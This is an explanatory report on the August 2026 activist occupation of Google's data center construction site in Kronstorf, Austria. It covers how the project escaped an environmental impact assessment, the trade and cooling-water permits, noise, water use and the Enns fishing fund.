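# The August 2026 roof protest at Google's data center site in Kronstorf, Austria

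## The protest in brief and the background to it

On Sunday, 30 August 2026, about 15 activists climbed onto the roof of a data center that Google is building in Kronstorf, Upper Austria, and demanded an immediate halt to construction. They held up a banner against the project, and some waved smoke flares, according to News.at's *Protestaktion gegen Google-Rechenzentrum in Oberösterreich* (2026). Attac Austria, an organisation critical of globalisation, supported them. Google had held the groundbreaking ceremony four months earlier, and no online services were running at the site yet for the occupation to interrupt.

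Kronstorf has about 3,490 residents and lies roughly midway between Vienna and Salzburg, according to PPC Land's *Google breaks ground on its first Austrian data center 18 years later* (2026). The disputed project has two stages. The first, a computer hall with offices, has its permits and is under construction. In July 2026 Google's company applied to add two more halls, and News.at reported that the activists' concrete aim was to prevent this expansion. In their press statement in Attac Österreich's _Aktivist*innen besetzen Google-Rechenzentrum in Kronstorf_, the activists also demanded a halt to the whole Kronstorf project and to every other data center planned in Austria.

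### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI. The computers use a lot of electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat, so the building needs a large, uninterrupted supply of both power and cooling. Most of the equipment around the computer hall provides this.

According to the trade permit that the district authority, the Bezirkshauptmannschaft Linz-Land (2025), issued for the first phase, the main building has a single storey and no basement. It is 289 metres long, 101 metres wide and about 11 metres high, and covers roughly the area of four football pitches. Four parallel bays of computers fill most of it, with offices and workshops at the south-eastern end. The grounds around it hold cooling towers, pump houses, water treatment buildings, batteries, emergency diesel generators and a substation that steps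 down power from the high-voltage grid. If the grid fails, the batteries supply power until the diesel generators have started. No more than about 160 people are expected on the grounds at once, according to the permit documents.

The activists call the Kronstorf plant a "hyperscaler", though strictly the term refers to a company. News.at describes a hyperscaler as a large provider of cloud computing and data storage. A hyperscale data center is a very large data center built for one of these companies. Google will own the Kronstorf center and fill it with its own machines, whereas smaller firms often rent space in shared data centers.

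Such a building can be used both to train AI models and to run them. A model of the kind behind chatbots is essentially a very long list of numbers, and training sets those numbers. A program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess about what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next guess. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, which for a large model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the model, which engineers call inference, does not change the numbers. The chips use them to calculate an answer to each request. A single answer takes very little electricity compared with a training run, but requests keep coming, and with enough users their total consumption can exceed that of training.

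A company can train a model wherever it finds enough power, because no user is waiting for the result, but services for customers benefit from being close to them. In Google's (2026) announcement of the groundbreaking, Werner Pamminger, who heads the state's business agency, named short delays as an advantage of nearby data centers.

The same hall can be used for both kinds of work, as well as for ordinary storage and web services. Google said that Kronstorf would meet "growing demand for Google's digital services and AI capabilities" but did not say how much capacity each would get. The activists say the site will mostly be used to train and run AI. Official papers give little detail on how the capacity is divided. The oldest, a ruling from 2007, describes the purpose of the buildings only as data processing by computer.

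### Megawatts and terawatt-hours

Megawatts measure the electric power a plant draws at a given moment, while terawatt-hours measure the energy it uses over time. Drawing one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour, and a million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour.

Google's company has designed the first phase in Kronstorf for up to 150 megawatts. If it drew that much in all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use about 1.31 terawatt-hours. News.at's *Google in Kronstorf* (2026) gives this annual figure and compares it with the consumption of 375,000 households, at about 3,500 kilowatt-hours each. The figure is an upper limit because it assumes full load all year.

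By the same calculation, 500 megawatts comes to roughly 4.4 terawatt-hours a year. SOLID's *500 Megawatt für KI* gives 500 megawatts as Google's figure for a possible full build-out, so the total includes the first 150 megawatts.

### The parties

Google has had an office in Austria since 2006, but Kronstorf is the first data center it has built and owned there (BeBeez, *Google breaks ground on data center in Kronstorf, Austria*, 2026). The company promises 100 direct jobs.

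Volo zwei GmbH, a Vienna company that belongs to Google's Irish subsidiary Raiden Unlimited Company, holds the land and applies for the permits, so its name appears on the official documents. The site measures 497,729 square metres, just under 50 hectares, according to the EIA ruling by the Oö. Landesregierung (2020), the state government of Upper Austria. Some sources still give larger figures. The 70 hectares given by BeBeez fits the original purchase, since PPC Land reports that Google bought the land in late 2008 and sold 20 hectares of it in 2018.

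The activist group Rechenzentren Nein Danke ("Data centers, no thanks") occupied the roof. Its press statement quotes an unnamed spokeswoman. Attac and the news agency APA sometimes write the group's name in the singular, as "Rechenzentrum Nein Danke".

Attac Austria reprinted that statement and added its own position. David Walch, speaking for Attac, wants digital infrastructure to be a public good under democratic control. Most of what the public learned that day about the group's reasons came through Attac, so it is a good source for what the activists demanded, though a partisan one on whether their claims are true.

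BIRK, the residents' initiative against the Kronstorf data center, is separate from the group on the roof. At a rally on 17 July 2026, it called for disclosure of all contracts between politicians and technology companies and an honest overall examination of noise, traffic and power grid security, as News.at's *Anträge für Ausbau zum "Google-Campus" eingereicht* (2026) reports.

The state's leading politicians back the project. Governor Thomas Stelzer and Markus Achleitner, the state minister for economic affairs, both of the conservative ÖVP, praised Google's decision at the groundbreaking.

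### Who decides what

An Austrian data center that needs no environmental impact assessment (EIA) gets its permits piece by piece, from different authorities under different laws.

The municipality of Kronstorf zones the land, and its mayor is the building authority. The affair began in 2007 with the municipality's plan to zone about 80 hectares as business land for a single company. The municipality also received the building application for the expansion.

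The district authority, the Bezirkshauptmannschaft Linz-Land, grants the trade permit required to build or run a commercial plant of this kind. It reviews the plant's effects on the neighbourhood, including noise and exhaust fumes, and matters such as fire protection. Under trade law, the authority must permit a plant that meets the legal conditions.

The state governor grants the water permit. The Kronstorf permit, published by the Oö. Landesregierung (2025), begins by stating that the governor decides as an organ of "indirect federal administration". In Austria, water law and trade law are federal, but state and district officials carry them out on the federation's behalf. Governor Stelzer therefore headed the state government that was courting the investor and was also the authority that ruled on the investor's wells.

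The state government rules on whether a project needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA). The ruling depends only on whether the project matches an entry in an annex to the EIA Act, which lists types of project, many with a size threshold. It does not depend on how harmful the project might be. In 2020 the state's environmental ombudsman warned that returned cooling water would warm the river Enns. The state government replied that this might matter in the later water procedure but was irrelevant to whether an EIA was needed, and it ruled that the data center did not need one.

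That ruling matters because an environmental impact assessment changes the procedure as well as the depth of the examination. Where the law requires one, the state government examines all the environmental effects together and decides on the permits in one combined procedure. Otherwise, each authority examines its own part. For example, News.at reports that the hearing on the expansion on 16 November 2026 dealt mainly with noise, and that groundwater was not on the agenda because Volo zwei already had its water permit.

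The federal parliament makes the EIA Act and can change its list of covered projects. The environmental organisation GLOBAL 2000 complained in APA-OTS's *Rechenzentrum Kronstorf* (2026) that data centers do not appear in the Act. ÖKOBÜRO's *Studie zur Einführung von Schwellenwerten für Datencenter im Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfungsgesetz (UVP-G)* (2026), the legal analysis behind this complaint, treats AI data centers as a new category of large industrial consumer that the existing rules fail to cover. By November the environment ministry had a draft that would generally require an EIA from 100 megawatts, according to MeinBezirk's *Debatte um UVP-Novelle* (2026). The first phase in Kronstorf alone exceeds that threshold by half, but the draft is not binding unless parliament passes it.

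The activists addressed their demands to the state and federal governments. On the day of the protest, however, the open applications for the expansion were with the municipality and the district authority, and the first phase already had its trade permit. The state and federal governments could influence the rules and the political climate, but they could not simply order a halt to construction.

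### Chronology

- 16 October 2007: the Oö. Landesregierung (2007) rules that zoning about 80 hectares in Kronstorf for a data-processing company requires no EIA.
- Late 2008: Google buys the land.
- 20 October 2020: the state government rules that Volo zwei's data center, with its emergency generators and cooling wells, requires no EIA.
- 7 February 2025: the governor grants the water permit.
- 16 December 2025: the district authority grants the trade permit for the first phase.
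- 23 April 2026: Google holds the groundbreaking ceremony, although groundwork has been under way since at least August 2025.
- 9 July 2026: Loy (2026), in *Google baut in Österreich einen Europa-Standort*, reports leaked plans for a much larger site.
- 28 July 2026: Achleitner confirms that the applications for the expansion are in.
- 30 August 2026: about 15 activists occupy the roof of the unfinished building.
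- 23 September 2026: Stadler (2026), in *Jetzt fix*, reports that Google needs no EIA; the state's re-check finds that the 2020 ruling also covers the expansion, according to Tips' *Google-Rechenzentrum in Kronstorf braucht keine neue UVP*.
- 10 November 2026: MeinBezirk reports on the draft EIA rule for data centers from 100 megawatts.
- 16 November 2026: the building and trade permit hearing on the expansion takes place in Kronstorf, without an immediate decision.

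## How the site was zoned and exempted from environmental assessment, 2007 to 2025

The state government of Upper Austria ruled in 2007 and again in 2020 that a data center in Kronstorf needed no environmental impact assessment (EIA). Both times it compared the plans with a list in the EIA Act and found no entry that covered them.

### How the EIA Act's list works

The list is Annex 1 of the Act. Its numbered entries set thresholds in different units, such as hectares of land or cubic metres of water per year. Projects in the first of the annex's three columns go through the full procedure, and projects in the second go through a simplified one. Projects in the third need an EIA only under special conditions, for instance in a protected area.

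When it is unclear whether a project needs an EIA, the developer or an authority involved in the permits can apply for a ruling. The state's environmental ombudsman, an official who represents the interests of the environment in such procedures, can also apply. The state government can open the procedure on its own initiative.

To decide whether a project needs an environmental assessment, the state government checks the developer's description against the wording and size threshold of each entry that might apply. For some entries in the third column, it also asks experts whether serious harm is likely.

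Data centers have no entry of their own in the list, so they can come under the Act only through the land they occupy or through equipment such as wells and generators. The environmental organisation VIRUS attributed this gap to the list's age, arguing in its press release, APA-OTS's *Rechenzentrum Kronsdorf* (2026), that lawmakers did not have such plants in mind when they drafted the Act.

### The ruling of 2007: 80 hectares for one business

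The municipality of Kronstorf itself applied for the first ruling, asking the state government to confirm that its plan to zone about 80 hectares for one company required no environmental impact assessment (EIA).

The decision of 16 October 2007, Land Oberösterreich's *Widmung eines Betriebsbaugebietes mit 80 ha und Ansiedlung eines Betriebs* (2007), describes a fully fenced site with several computer buildings, connecting roads and a staff car park, but does not name the company. Up to 200 people might eventually work there in shifts. The company needed a powerful grid connection, diesel generators for power cuts, and cooling water to keep the rooms at a constant temperature. The application justified the large area by citing security standards that called for easily surveyed grounds.

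The state government looked at entry 18, which covers industrial and commercial parks. These needed an EIA if they covered at least 50 hectares, or 25 hectares in certain protected areas. The Kronstorf site was well over 50 hectares. However, a footnote to the entry defines a park as land that a developer or operator opens up and equips for joint use by several businesses. Kronstorf was planning for only one business, so the state government concluded that the site was not a park, regardless of its size.

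This reading of the text is hard to fault, since the footnote requires several businesses. But it has the odd result that a group of small firms sharing 50 hectares would have needed an EIA, while a single firm taking 80 hectares did not.

The rest of the ruling is less detailed. The state government added in one sentence that the project fell under no other entries. It had just mentioned diesel generators and cooling water, the two features it would focus on in 2020, but gave no capacity for the generators or volume for the water.

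The state government presented its findings to the parties on 16 October 2007. All of them agreed, including the environmental ombudsman, Martin Donat, and the government issued the ruling the same day. Donat was still ombudsman in 2020, when his office argued that the law required an environmental impact assessment.

### From 80 hectares to 50

Google bought about 70 hectares in late 2008 but did not build on the land for more than a decade. Vindobona's *Digital Milestone in Upper Austria* (2026) describes the wait until the groundbreaking as nearly two decades of speculation. Google sold 20 hectares in 2018. According to Baxtel's *Google*, an entry in a commercial data center directory, that land went back to local authorities, though a directory is weak evidence of who bought it.

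The remaining site is 2,271 square metres short of 50 hectares, the size from which industrial parks needed an EIA in 2007. The threshold made no difference, because by the reasoning of 2007 a site for a single company is not an industrial park at any size, and the state government did not reconsider the entry for industrial parks in 2020.

Preparations had resumed before the second ruling. The trade permit for the first phase, Bezirkshauptmannschaft Linz-Land's *Errichtung und Betrieb eines Rechenzentrums im Standort Kronstorf* (2025), lists the documents it is based on, including a draft operating agreement from the grid company Netz Oberösterreich, dated April 2019, and a draft grid access contract from March 2020.

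### The ruling of 2020: cooling water and diesel engines

The second ruling, Land Oberösterreich's *Versorgung eines Rechenzentrums mit Notstrom und Kühlwasser in der Marktgemeinde Kronstorf* (2020), answered an application from Volo zwei. The company described a campus of several buildings, which it expected to build in two or three phases. The state government checked two features of the plan against the list.

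The first was the cooling water, which Volo zwei wanted to pump from wells beside the Enns, where river water seeps through the bank into the ground. Entry 32 requires an EIA for groundwater withdrawals of 10 million cubic metres a year or more, and the company promised to stay below 6 million. The ombudsman accepted that the volume was too small to require an EIA under that entry. He asked whether a separate rule for protected groundwater areas might apply, but the state government checked its maps and found no such area on the site.

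The generators were harder to classify. Entry 4 covers thermal power stations and other combustion plants with a fuel heat capacity of at least 200 megawatts. Fuel heat capacity is the heat that the burning fuel releases at full output, which is always more than the electricity produced. Volo zwei stated that its generators could together exceed 200 megawatts once the whole site was built. The dispute was therefore about whether a set of emergency diesel generators counts as a thermal power station or other combustion plant.

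The ombudsman conceded that the generators would not run continuously like a power station. But he still considered them "other combustion plants" above the threshold, so in his view an EIA was mandatory.

The state government rejected both categories. It relied on a legal commentary that defines a thermal power station as a plant that turns the energy in fuel first into heat, then into motion and finally into electricity. It argued that a diesel engine produces motion directly to drive the generator, and that the by-product heat goes unused.

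The state government then held that a plant is not a combustion plant just because it gives off heat, and that its operator must run it in order to use the heat as heat. The Kronstorf engines were meant to drive generators, and their heat was a waste product.

The first half of this argument gets the physics wrong. A diesel engine's motion comes from heat, because burning fuel heats the gas in the cylinder, which expands and pushes the piston. The commentary that the state government quoted even gives gas turbines as an example of the machines in a thermal power station, and a gas turbine also burns fuel internally and uses the hot gas to turn the generator. Wolfgang Rehm, the EIA expert at VIRUS, made the same criticism in a 2026 statement carried by APA-OTS, saying that the ruling rested on a completely false physical assumption.

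The second half is more defensible, because the German word for combustion plant, *Feuerungsanlage*, suggests a furnace or boiler, and the commentary supported the state government's reading. But that reading helps the state government only if the engines also fall outside the first category, and the argument that they do depends on the mistaken physics.

Another reasonable argument was that the generators would run too rarely to count as a power station. The application put the grid's reliability at one failure in 306 years, with an average repair time of just over three hours and a second grid connection in reserve. The state government used this point only to explain why nobody would recover the waste heat. The argument would also have had to overcome the ombudsman's view that the threshold depends on capacity, regardless of running time.

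If the definition had included the engines, the first phase alone would very probably have required an EIA. The later trade permit allows 36 generators of about 2,900 kilowatts each for that phase, or 104 megawatts of electricity in total. It also covers smaller diesel engines for the sprinkler pumps, which need about 500 kilowatts of fuel heat to produce 200 kilowatts of mechanical power. At the same ratio, the 36 generators would need about 260 megawatts of fuel heat.

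The state of Lower Austria has since reached a different result under the same federal Act. Stadler reports that it requires an EIA for a data center of similar size, and VIRUS cited the state's handling of the planned center in Leopoldsdorf as the example to follow. The two projects may differ in legally relevant ways, but the contrast makes it hard to present the Kronstorf outcome as the only possible one.

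### The other objections in 2020

The district authority complained that the application did not make clear how many generators Volo zwei wanted. It recalled from an earlier meeting that the company was planning between two and ten data centers, each with a large diesel store. It warned that just a few generators might bring the site to 2,500 tonnes of petroleum products, the threshold at which stricter rules on major industrial accidents, known as the Seveso rules, apply.

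The state government replied that the EIA Act has its own thresholds, to which the Seveso limit was irrelevant. It pointed the company to the warning for the later trade procedure. The first phase is well below the limit, with 36 tanks holding a total of 792,000 litres, or roughly 660 tonnes. Two more halls, each with the same storage, would bring the site to about 2,000 tonnes, still under the limit.

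The municipality did not oppose the project but asked for compliance with guidelines it had drawn up with the ombudsman to protect residents and the environment. The state government replied that the guidelines could not influence a ruling about thresholds, and passed them on to the company.

The ombudsman also found the application too vague to judge and wanted the state government to demand a better one or reject it. The state government considered the documents sufficient because it needed to know only the maximum volume of water and that the generators would be diesel engines. Under its reasoning, diesel engines fall outside the entry regardless of their number, so a company could obtain a ruling for a whole campus without saying how many generators it would install.

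The ruling became final after being open to appeal for four weeks. Tips reported that, in its September 2026 re-check, the state held that a new EIA was impossible because the ruling also covered the expansion.

### Electricity and land

Electricity use was not a criterion in either ruling. None of the entries the state government tested depends on it, and neither ruling contains a figure for how much the data center would consume. In 2007 the state government noted that the company needed a powerful grid connection, and in 2020 it recorded how rarely the grid failed. The only megawatts it considered in 2020 were those of the backup generators, which do not run while the data center draws power from the grid. According to MeinBezirk, the environment ministry's draft of November 2026 would make electricity use a criterion by setting a threshold of 100 megawatts for data centers.

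The list treats land just as unevenly. In October 2024 the state government ruled on another Kronstorf project, a warehouse for the drugstore chain dm (Land Oberösterreich, *Verteilerzentrum Kronstorf*, 2024). Logistics centers do appear on the list, and they need an EIA from 10 hectares. From 5 hectares of unsealed land, the state government must check whether the individual project would seriously harm land and soil. The warehouse was to take up 8.43 hectares, so the state government commissioned a soil expert.

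The expert found that the soil there was highly fertile and good at absorbing rain, but he expected no serious harm because dm would spread the topsoil on nearby fields and grow plants on part of its roofs. The ombudsman objected again, arguing that the land needed for these measures would push the project above 10 hectares. The state government decided that the warehouse needed no EIA.

dm also avoided a full assessment, but only after an expert had examined the soil. The data center's EIA rulings involved no such examination, although its first phase alone includes nearly 14 hectares of roofs and paved surfaces, by the figures in the trade permit. Construction would cover 22 hectares across all stages, News.at reports. The comparison is limited because the two rulings apply versions of the Act four years apart, but it does show how much the scrutiny a project receives depends on whether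 lawmakers have written an entry for that kind of building.

### The trade permit of December 2025

With no EIA required, Volo zwei applied to the district authority for the trade permit for its first phase on 30 September 2024. The authority held a hearing on 13 November 2025 and granted the permit on 16 December.

The permit covers the computer hall, the offices, the substation and the technical plant around them, all of which may operate day and night. Twelve cooling towers can each remove 16 megawatts of heat. Eleven run permanently and one is kept in reserve. Solar panels on the roof will supply up to 1 megawatt, less than one per cent of the 150 megawatts the company has designed the first phase for. The authority expects up to 13 lorry deliveries and 148 car arrivals a day. The permit does not cover the wells and pipes for the cooling water.

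It comes with 82 conditions. Many are routine, such as emergency exits that open outwards and regular checks of the electrical equipment. Others concern the surroundings:

- The generators may run only in emergencies and for tests, and the company must record their hours. The planned tests add up to about 18.5 hours a year for each machine.
- Their exhaust may contain at most 750 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre. This is almost eight times the 95 milligrams that the company expects after catalytic cleaning.
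- The company must have the groundwater analysed every quarter in the first year and annually after that, and send the results to the state's water inspectors.
- Tanks and pipes for hazardous liquids need a leak test every five years.

The official experts found the effects on neighbours acceptable. Even with all 36 generators running in a blackout, the highest half-hourly level of nitrogen dioxide from the plant was 38 micrograms per cubic metre, well below the legal limit of 200.

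Noise was harder to judge. The nearest houses are about 300 metres away. At the worst-affected one, the plant would raise the average background noise on a normal weekday night by 7 decibels to 31, and by 8.5 decibels to 33 when hot weather requires more cooling. The authority's technical expert noted that the usual comparison is with the quietest hour, when the instruments had measured only 20 decibels. On that basis, the hot-weather increase is 13 decibels. An increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud to most people.

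The medical expert instead assessed the absolute noise level. The plant would produce 33 decibels, less than the existing night-time average of at least 36 decibels and the 45-decibel threshold up to which housing counts as undisturbed at night. He therefore expected no disturbed sleep. Both experts can be right, because residents of a very quiet place may still hear a plant that is quiet by ordinary standards.

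### Who could object

Neighbours may take part in a trade procedure only to defend their own rights, by claiming a danger to their life, health or property, or a nuisance such as noise, smell, smoke, dust or vibration. They lose their standing if they don't raise such a claim by the end of the hearing. General concerns about electricity supply, climate or the purpose of the computers are not valid grounds.

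The authority also has to judge the project as the company submits it. Bezirkshauptmannschaft Linz-Land stressed that the applicant decides the project's scope and that officials may not redesign it. Volo zwei could therefore apply for one hall first and, seven months after receiving the permit, for two more.

All the objections failed. The authority dismissed one man's general objection to the project because he had not named any right of his own. A farming couple feared that vapour from the cooling towers would spread fungus in their fields and make the fields less profitable. The authority found no evidence that the vapour would spread fungus, and added that lower earnings do not count as damage to property. The law protects a neighbour's property only if the plant threatens its substance or makes normal use impossible.

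A forest owner objected that ice from the vapour would break his trees. The forestry expert said the towers can release up to 140 litres of water a second as vapour, or about 500 tonnes an hour. He compared this with roughly 300 tonnes for the Voest steelworks in Linz and said it was comparable to the output of the city's entire industrial area. He still saw little danger to the trees, which stand 400 to 500 metres from the towers. The company calculated that the visible plumes reach no further than 80 metres, and Kronstorf has only five to ten days a year when the temperature stays below freezing.

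After the decision, the public could inspect the file at the district office from 9 February to 27 March 2026, according to Bezirkshauptmannschaft Linz-Land's *Bekanntmachung nach § 77a Abs 7 Gewerbeordnung 1994* (2026). The public had also been able to inspect the application before the decision.

The objection with the most support concerned water. A family that draws its drinking water from a well at home feared that the data center would lower the water table. They asked for safeguards and for a finding on who would be liable for damage, and eleven other residents signed a list in support. The authority replied that only the withdrawal of cooling water could affect their well, and that the withdrawal was not part of the project before it. It did not examine whether the family's fear was justified. The governor had approved the withdrawal in a separate procedure almost nine months before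 the family wrote.

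## The cooling water permit of February 2025

The governor approved the withdrawal on 7 February 2025 (Land Oberösterreich, *Kühlwasserentnahme und Kühlwasserableitung*, 2025). Volo zwei had applied in July 2020, and the hearing took place that November, more than four years before the decision. The permit drew little attention at first. The figure of 200 litres a second first came up in a podcast in April 2026, fourteen months after the approval, according to *Aufgeheizt und durstig*, an article in the news magazine profil (Prchal, 2026).

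### How the cooling works

The wells beside the Enns draw bank filtrate, which is river water filtered through the gravel of the bank. Some accounts of the project call it river water and others groundwater. Both are partly right, because the water is pumped from the ground but the river replenishes it. One well already exists, and the company may add three more. Prchal also names the river Traun as a source, but the permit covers only the four wells at the Enns.

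Pipes carry the water to the site, about 800 metres from the river. According to the trade permit from Bezirkshauptmannschaft Linz-Land, the company stores it there in two cylindrical water towers, treats it with chemicals and feeds it to the cooling towers.

A separate loop of water collects the heat from the computers. This water leaves the halls at 36 °C and must return at 21.1 °C. The two circuits meet in a heat exchanger, where heat passes through metal plates without the water mixing. Each cooling unit handles about 924 cubic metres of loop water an hour. Cooling that much water by 14.9 degrees removes 16 megawatts of heat, which matches the capacity stated in the trade permit.

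In a cooling tower, the warmed well water runs down through a stream of air, and a small part of it evaporates, which cools the rest. Each cubic metre that evaporates carries off nearly 0.7 megawatt-hours of heat, so removing one megawatt of heat uses about 1.5 cubic metres of water an hour.

The method uses little electricity and can cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air. On a 30-degree day with fairly dry air, a good tower can cool water to the low twenties. That is close to the 21.1 °C the computers need. Water-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators, supplement the towers.

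When water evaporates in the cooling tower, its dissolved minerals stay behind and would eventually coat the pipes and heat exchangers with scale. To prevent this, the operator continually drains some of the concentrated water and replaces it with fresh water. After further treatment, the drained water flows back into the Enns warmer and saltier than when it was taken out.

### The limits and the water balance

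The permit caps both flows over four different periods:

| Period | Withdrawal from the wells | Return to the Enns |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 202.78 litres | 98.89 litres |
| Hour | 730 m³ | 355 m³ |
| Day | 15,200 m³ | 5,776 m³ |
| Year | 5,550,000 m³ | 2,108,356 m³ |

The yearly limits are almost exactly 365 times the daily ones, so the company may use its full daily allowance all year, including in a summer drought. If it pumped at the full hourly rate, it would reach the daily limit after just under 21 hours.

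Opponents of the project overlooked this daily limit. Austria Compass, reporting on the protest of 30 August 2026, gave their figure as 17.5 million litres a day, which is the hourly limit multiplied by 24 (17,520 cubic metres). The daily limit is 15.2 million litres, so their figure is about 15 per cent too high. It also doesn't subtract the water that is returned.

If the company withdraws and returns as much water as the daily limits allow, 9,424 cubic metres a day, or 62 per cent of the withdrawal, do not return to the river. Nearly all of this water leaves the towers as vapour, and the water drained from them contains about 2.6 times as much dissolved mineral per litre as the well water. The loss could be larger, because the permit caps the return but sets no minimum. If the company let the minerals build up further before draining the towers, it would return less water, with more minerals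 per litre.

The first phase alone should stay well below these limits. Removing 150 megawatts of heat purely by evaporation would take about 5,300 cubic metres of water a day. If the same share were drained off, the wells would need to supply about 8,600 cubic metres, or 57 per cent of the daily limit. In cold weather, the towers need less water because some of the heat passes straight into the air. The permit therefore leaves room for growth, which is consistent with an application for a campus in several phases.

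Using the heat elsewhere would also save water, because the towers would have less heat to remove. Google announced that the building would be equipped to supply heat to outside users. Vindobona reported that the company would give the heat away, though the local connection still had to be settled. Residents and environmental groups told Prchal that the heat was going to waste.

So far their criticism is consistent with the approved plans. The trade permit describes only one use of waste heat in detail, which is heating the company's own buildings with a 160.6-kilowatt heat pump. That capacity is about a thousandth of the heat the computers would give off at full load. Until the heat recovery works, a temporary oil boiler may heat the offices for up to six months. The 36 °C water would also be too cool for most existing district heating networks without another heat pump.

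### What the withdrawal means for the Enns

The permit does not give the river's flow, but the lower Enns carries very roughly 200 cubic metres a second on long-term average. At that flow, the full daily withdrawal is about 0.09 per cent of the river's water, and the part that evaporates is about 0.05 per cent. If a drought cut the flow to a quarter, the shares would rise to about 0.35 and 0.2 per cent. Even in a dry summer, a loss of this size would hardly affect the flow of the river as a whole.

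In 2020, the state environmental ombudsman warned of a marked warming of the Enns. He noted that a dam holds the river back at this point and said he knew of no measures to reduce the warming.

A simple mixing calculation gives a much smaller effect for the river as a whole. If 98.89 litres a second at 30 °C mix fully with the river at its average flow and 18 °C, the river warms by less than a hundredth of a degree. In winter, with the river at 4 °C and a quarter of its average flow, it warms by about a twentieth of a degree. Even if all the water from the wells came back at 30 °C, the warming would only double.

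The ombudsman may still be right about the stretch near the outlet, because a calculation for the whole river cannot rule out local warming. Dammed water moves slowly and mixes poorly, so a band of warmer water can follow the bank for some distance and affect fish and their spawn there.

The permit does not show how the official experts dealt with the objection. In a few lines of reasoning, the governor cites the hearing and the expert opinions and concludes that the project harms neither public interests nor existing rights. The conditions limit the temperature of the returned water but not how much the river may warm. Any fuller answer would be in the record of the 2020 hearing, which forms part of the permit.

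Even a withdrawal that is tiny for the river can lower the water table around the pumps and affect nearby wells. The residents' initiative told Prchal that groundwater levels were already falling because of climate change. When she asked Google about this, the company pointed to its aim of replenishing more water worldwide by 2030 than it consumes. Google could meet that target with projects on other rivers, so it doesn't address the concern about wells in Kronstorf.

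### Temperature, chemicals and monitoring

The returned water may not exceed 30 °C, but up to 20 per cent of the readings in any six-hour period may be higher. The company has to measure the temperature at least once a minute, and the water passes if the 80th percentile of the readings for each period is no higher than 30 °C.

Each six-hour period has 360 readings, of which 72 can be above the limit, so the water could be too warm for up to 72 minutes and still pass. The percentile is the same whether those readings are 31 °C or 40 °C. The company must highlight and explain any breach of the limit. It must also log each day's highest reading and average next to the four percentiles, so a short, sharp peak would appear in the records.

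The permit describes the returned water as polluted only by heat. Its own conditions suggest otherwise, because they also set chemical limits:

- Free chlorine may not exceed 0.3 milligrams per litre. Operators use chlorine to keep bacteria and algae from growing in cooling towers.
- Organic halogen compounds, which form when chlorine reacts with organic matter, may not exceed 0.15 milligrams per litre. Up to 0.5 milligrams is allowed in the water from a single tower just after a heavy dose of chemicals.
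- The pH must stay between 6.5 and 8.5.
- Suspended solids may not exceed 30 milligrams per litre.

There are also limits for organic carbon, chemical oxygen demand and detergents, but none for total salt content.

All the drained water has to pass a single checkpoint, where instruments continuously record its volume, temperature, pH, chlorine and organic carbon. Four times a year, an officially recognised outside tester has to take samples and check the instruments. The state's water inspectors receive the results every quarter and may enter the plant and take their own samples at any time during operating hours.

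A separate yearly report covers the wells' daily volumes, water temperature and water levels. The first is due by 31 March 2028. These rules would make it hard to exceed the limits for long without leaving evidence. But the company does most of the measuring itself, and the permit does not require anyone to publish the results.

### When the permit runs out

The permit lasts only as long as Volo zwei has an easement, a right to use someone else's land, from the hydropower company Ennskraftwerke. The current agreement ends on 31 December 2032. If the two companies extend it, the permit continues until 31 December 2047 at the latest.

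The company also has to finish the wells and pipes by 31 December 2027, or the permit lapses. If it took until then, its water supply would be secure for only five years before it needed a new agreement with Ennskraftwerke. Cooling the whole plant depends on the hydropower company's consent, though nothing suggests that it would refuse.

The withdrawal limits are provisional and apply until the authority has inspected the finished installation. The company must submit operating data for this inspection after the installation has run for five months. The authority could then set different limits if the wells do not perform as planned.

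### The fishing agreement and the Enns fund

At the hearing in November 2020, Volo zwei reached an agreement with a private holder of fishing rights and the angling club Angelsportverein Steyr 1923. The governor recorded the agreement in the permit at their request. The company promised 632,505 euros for projects to improve the Enns.

The company pays one cent for each cubic metre of water it is permitted to return over 30 years. At 2,108,356 cubic metres a year, that is about 63 million cubic metres. The calculation excludes the water that evaporates, and it covers 30 years although the permit can last less than 23.

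The company will pay in two equal parts. The first is due once the first data center building goes into permanent operation after its trial run. The second is due when the site returns more than 700,000 cubic metres a year, about a third of the permitted volume. At full load, the first phase alone would return roughly 1.2 million cubic metres a year.

To use the money, the provincial fisheries association, or an applicant it proposes, has to submit a project with a budget to the environmental ombudsman. The ombudsman approves the project only if he expects it to noticeably improve the river's ecology. A company representative takes part in the review but may object only if a project would break the law. Any money unspent after 30 years goes back to the company.

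At the groundbreaking in April 2026, Google announced "a new fund" to improve the Enns ecosystem. Vindobona reported that the company was working with the provincial fisheries association and would support projects such as "We Nature Enns", which aims to bring the river closer to its natural state. In July, Google told Prchal it would give the association "significant" funds.

The fund has the same purpose as the 2020 agreement and involves the same association, so some or all of the money may be the same. However, under the agreement the association applies for money and the ombudsman decides, while Google's reply to Prchal describes the association as the recipient. The agreement also requires no payment until the first building is running, so a payment in 2026 would be either early or additional.

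Vindobona does not give the size of the fund, which would help to settle this. If the fund holds about 632,500 euros, Google will have announced as new a payment its subsidiary had promised more than five years earlier. A much larger fund would include new money. In either case, the money would pay for better habitats, which may help the fish but would not replace the water lost to evaporation.

### The pumping tests and the question of dry cooling

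The permit also allowed Volo zwei to test the three new wells. In a pumping test, engineers draw water at a fixed rate until the level in the well stops falling, then raise the rate and wait again. The drop at each step indicates how much water the gravel can supply in the long run. The permit set three steps of 40, 70 and 88 litres a second, with the water going into the Enns through temporary pipes.

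The company also had to record the water temperature and have samples analysed at the start and end, for instance for hardness, chloride, iron and manganese. These values affect how quickly scale and deposits form in the towers. The company also had to evaluate water levels in the surrounding wells, so the tests are the best available evidence on whether the withdrawal would affect household wells. The district authority had declined to examine that fear in the trade procedure.

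The tests may not fully settle that fear. At full withdrawal, each of the four wells would have to supply about 51 litres a second on average, so pumping 88 litres a second from a single well would be a demanding test. If the 88-litre limit applies to all three wells together, it is less than half of the permitted total, and the engineers would have to estimate how full operation would affect the neighbours.

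By the November 2026 permit hearing on the expansion, Google and the opponents disagreed about whether the tests were over. News.at reported that the opponents said the tests would run until the end of the year. Google replied that they were finished but that the result was not yet available. The original permission for the tests had expired on 31 December 2025, so any pumping in 2026 would have needed an extension or a new permit, neither of which News.at mentions.

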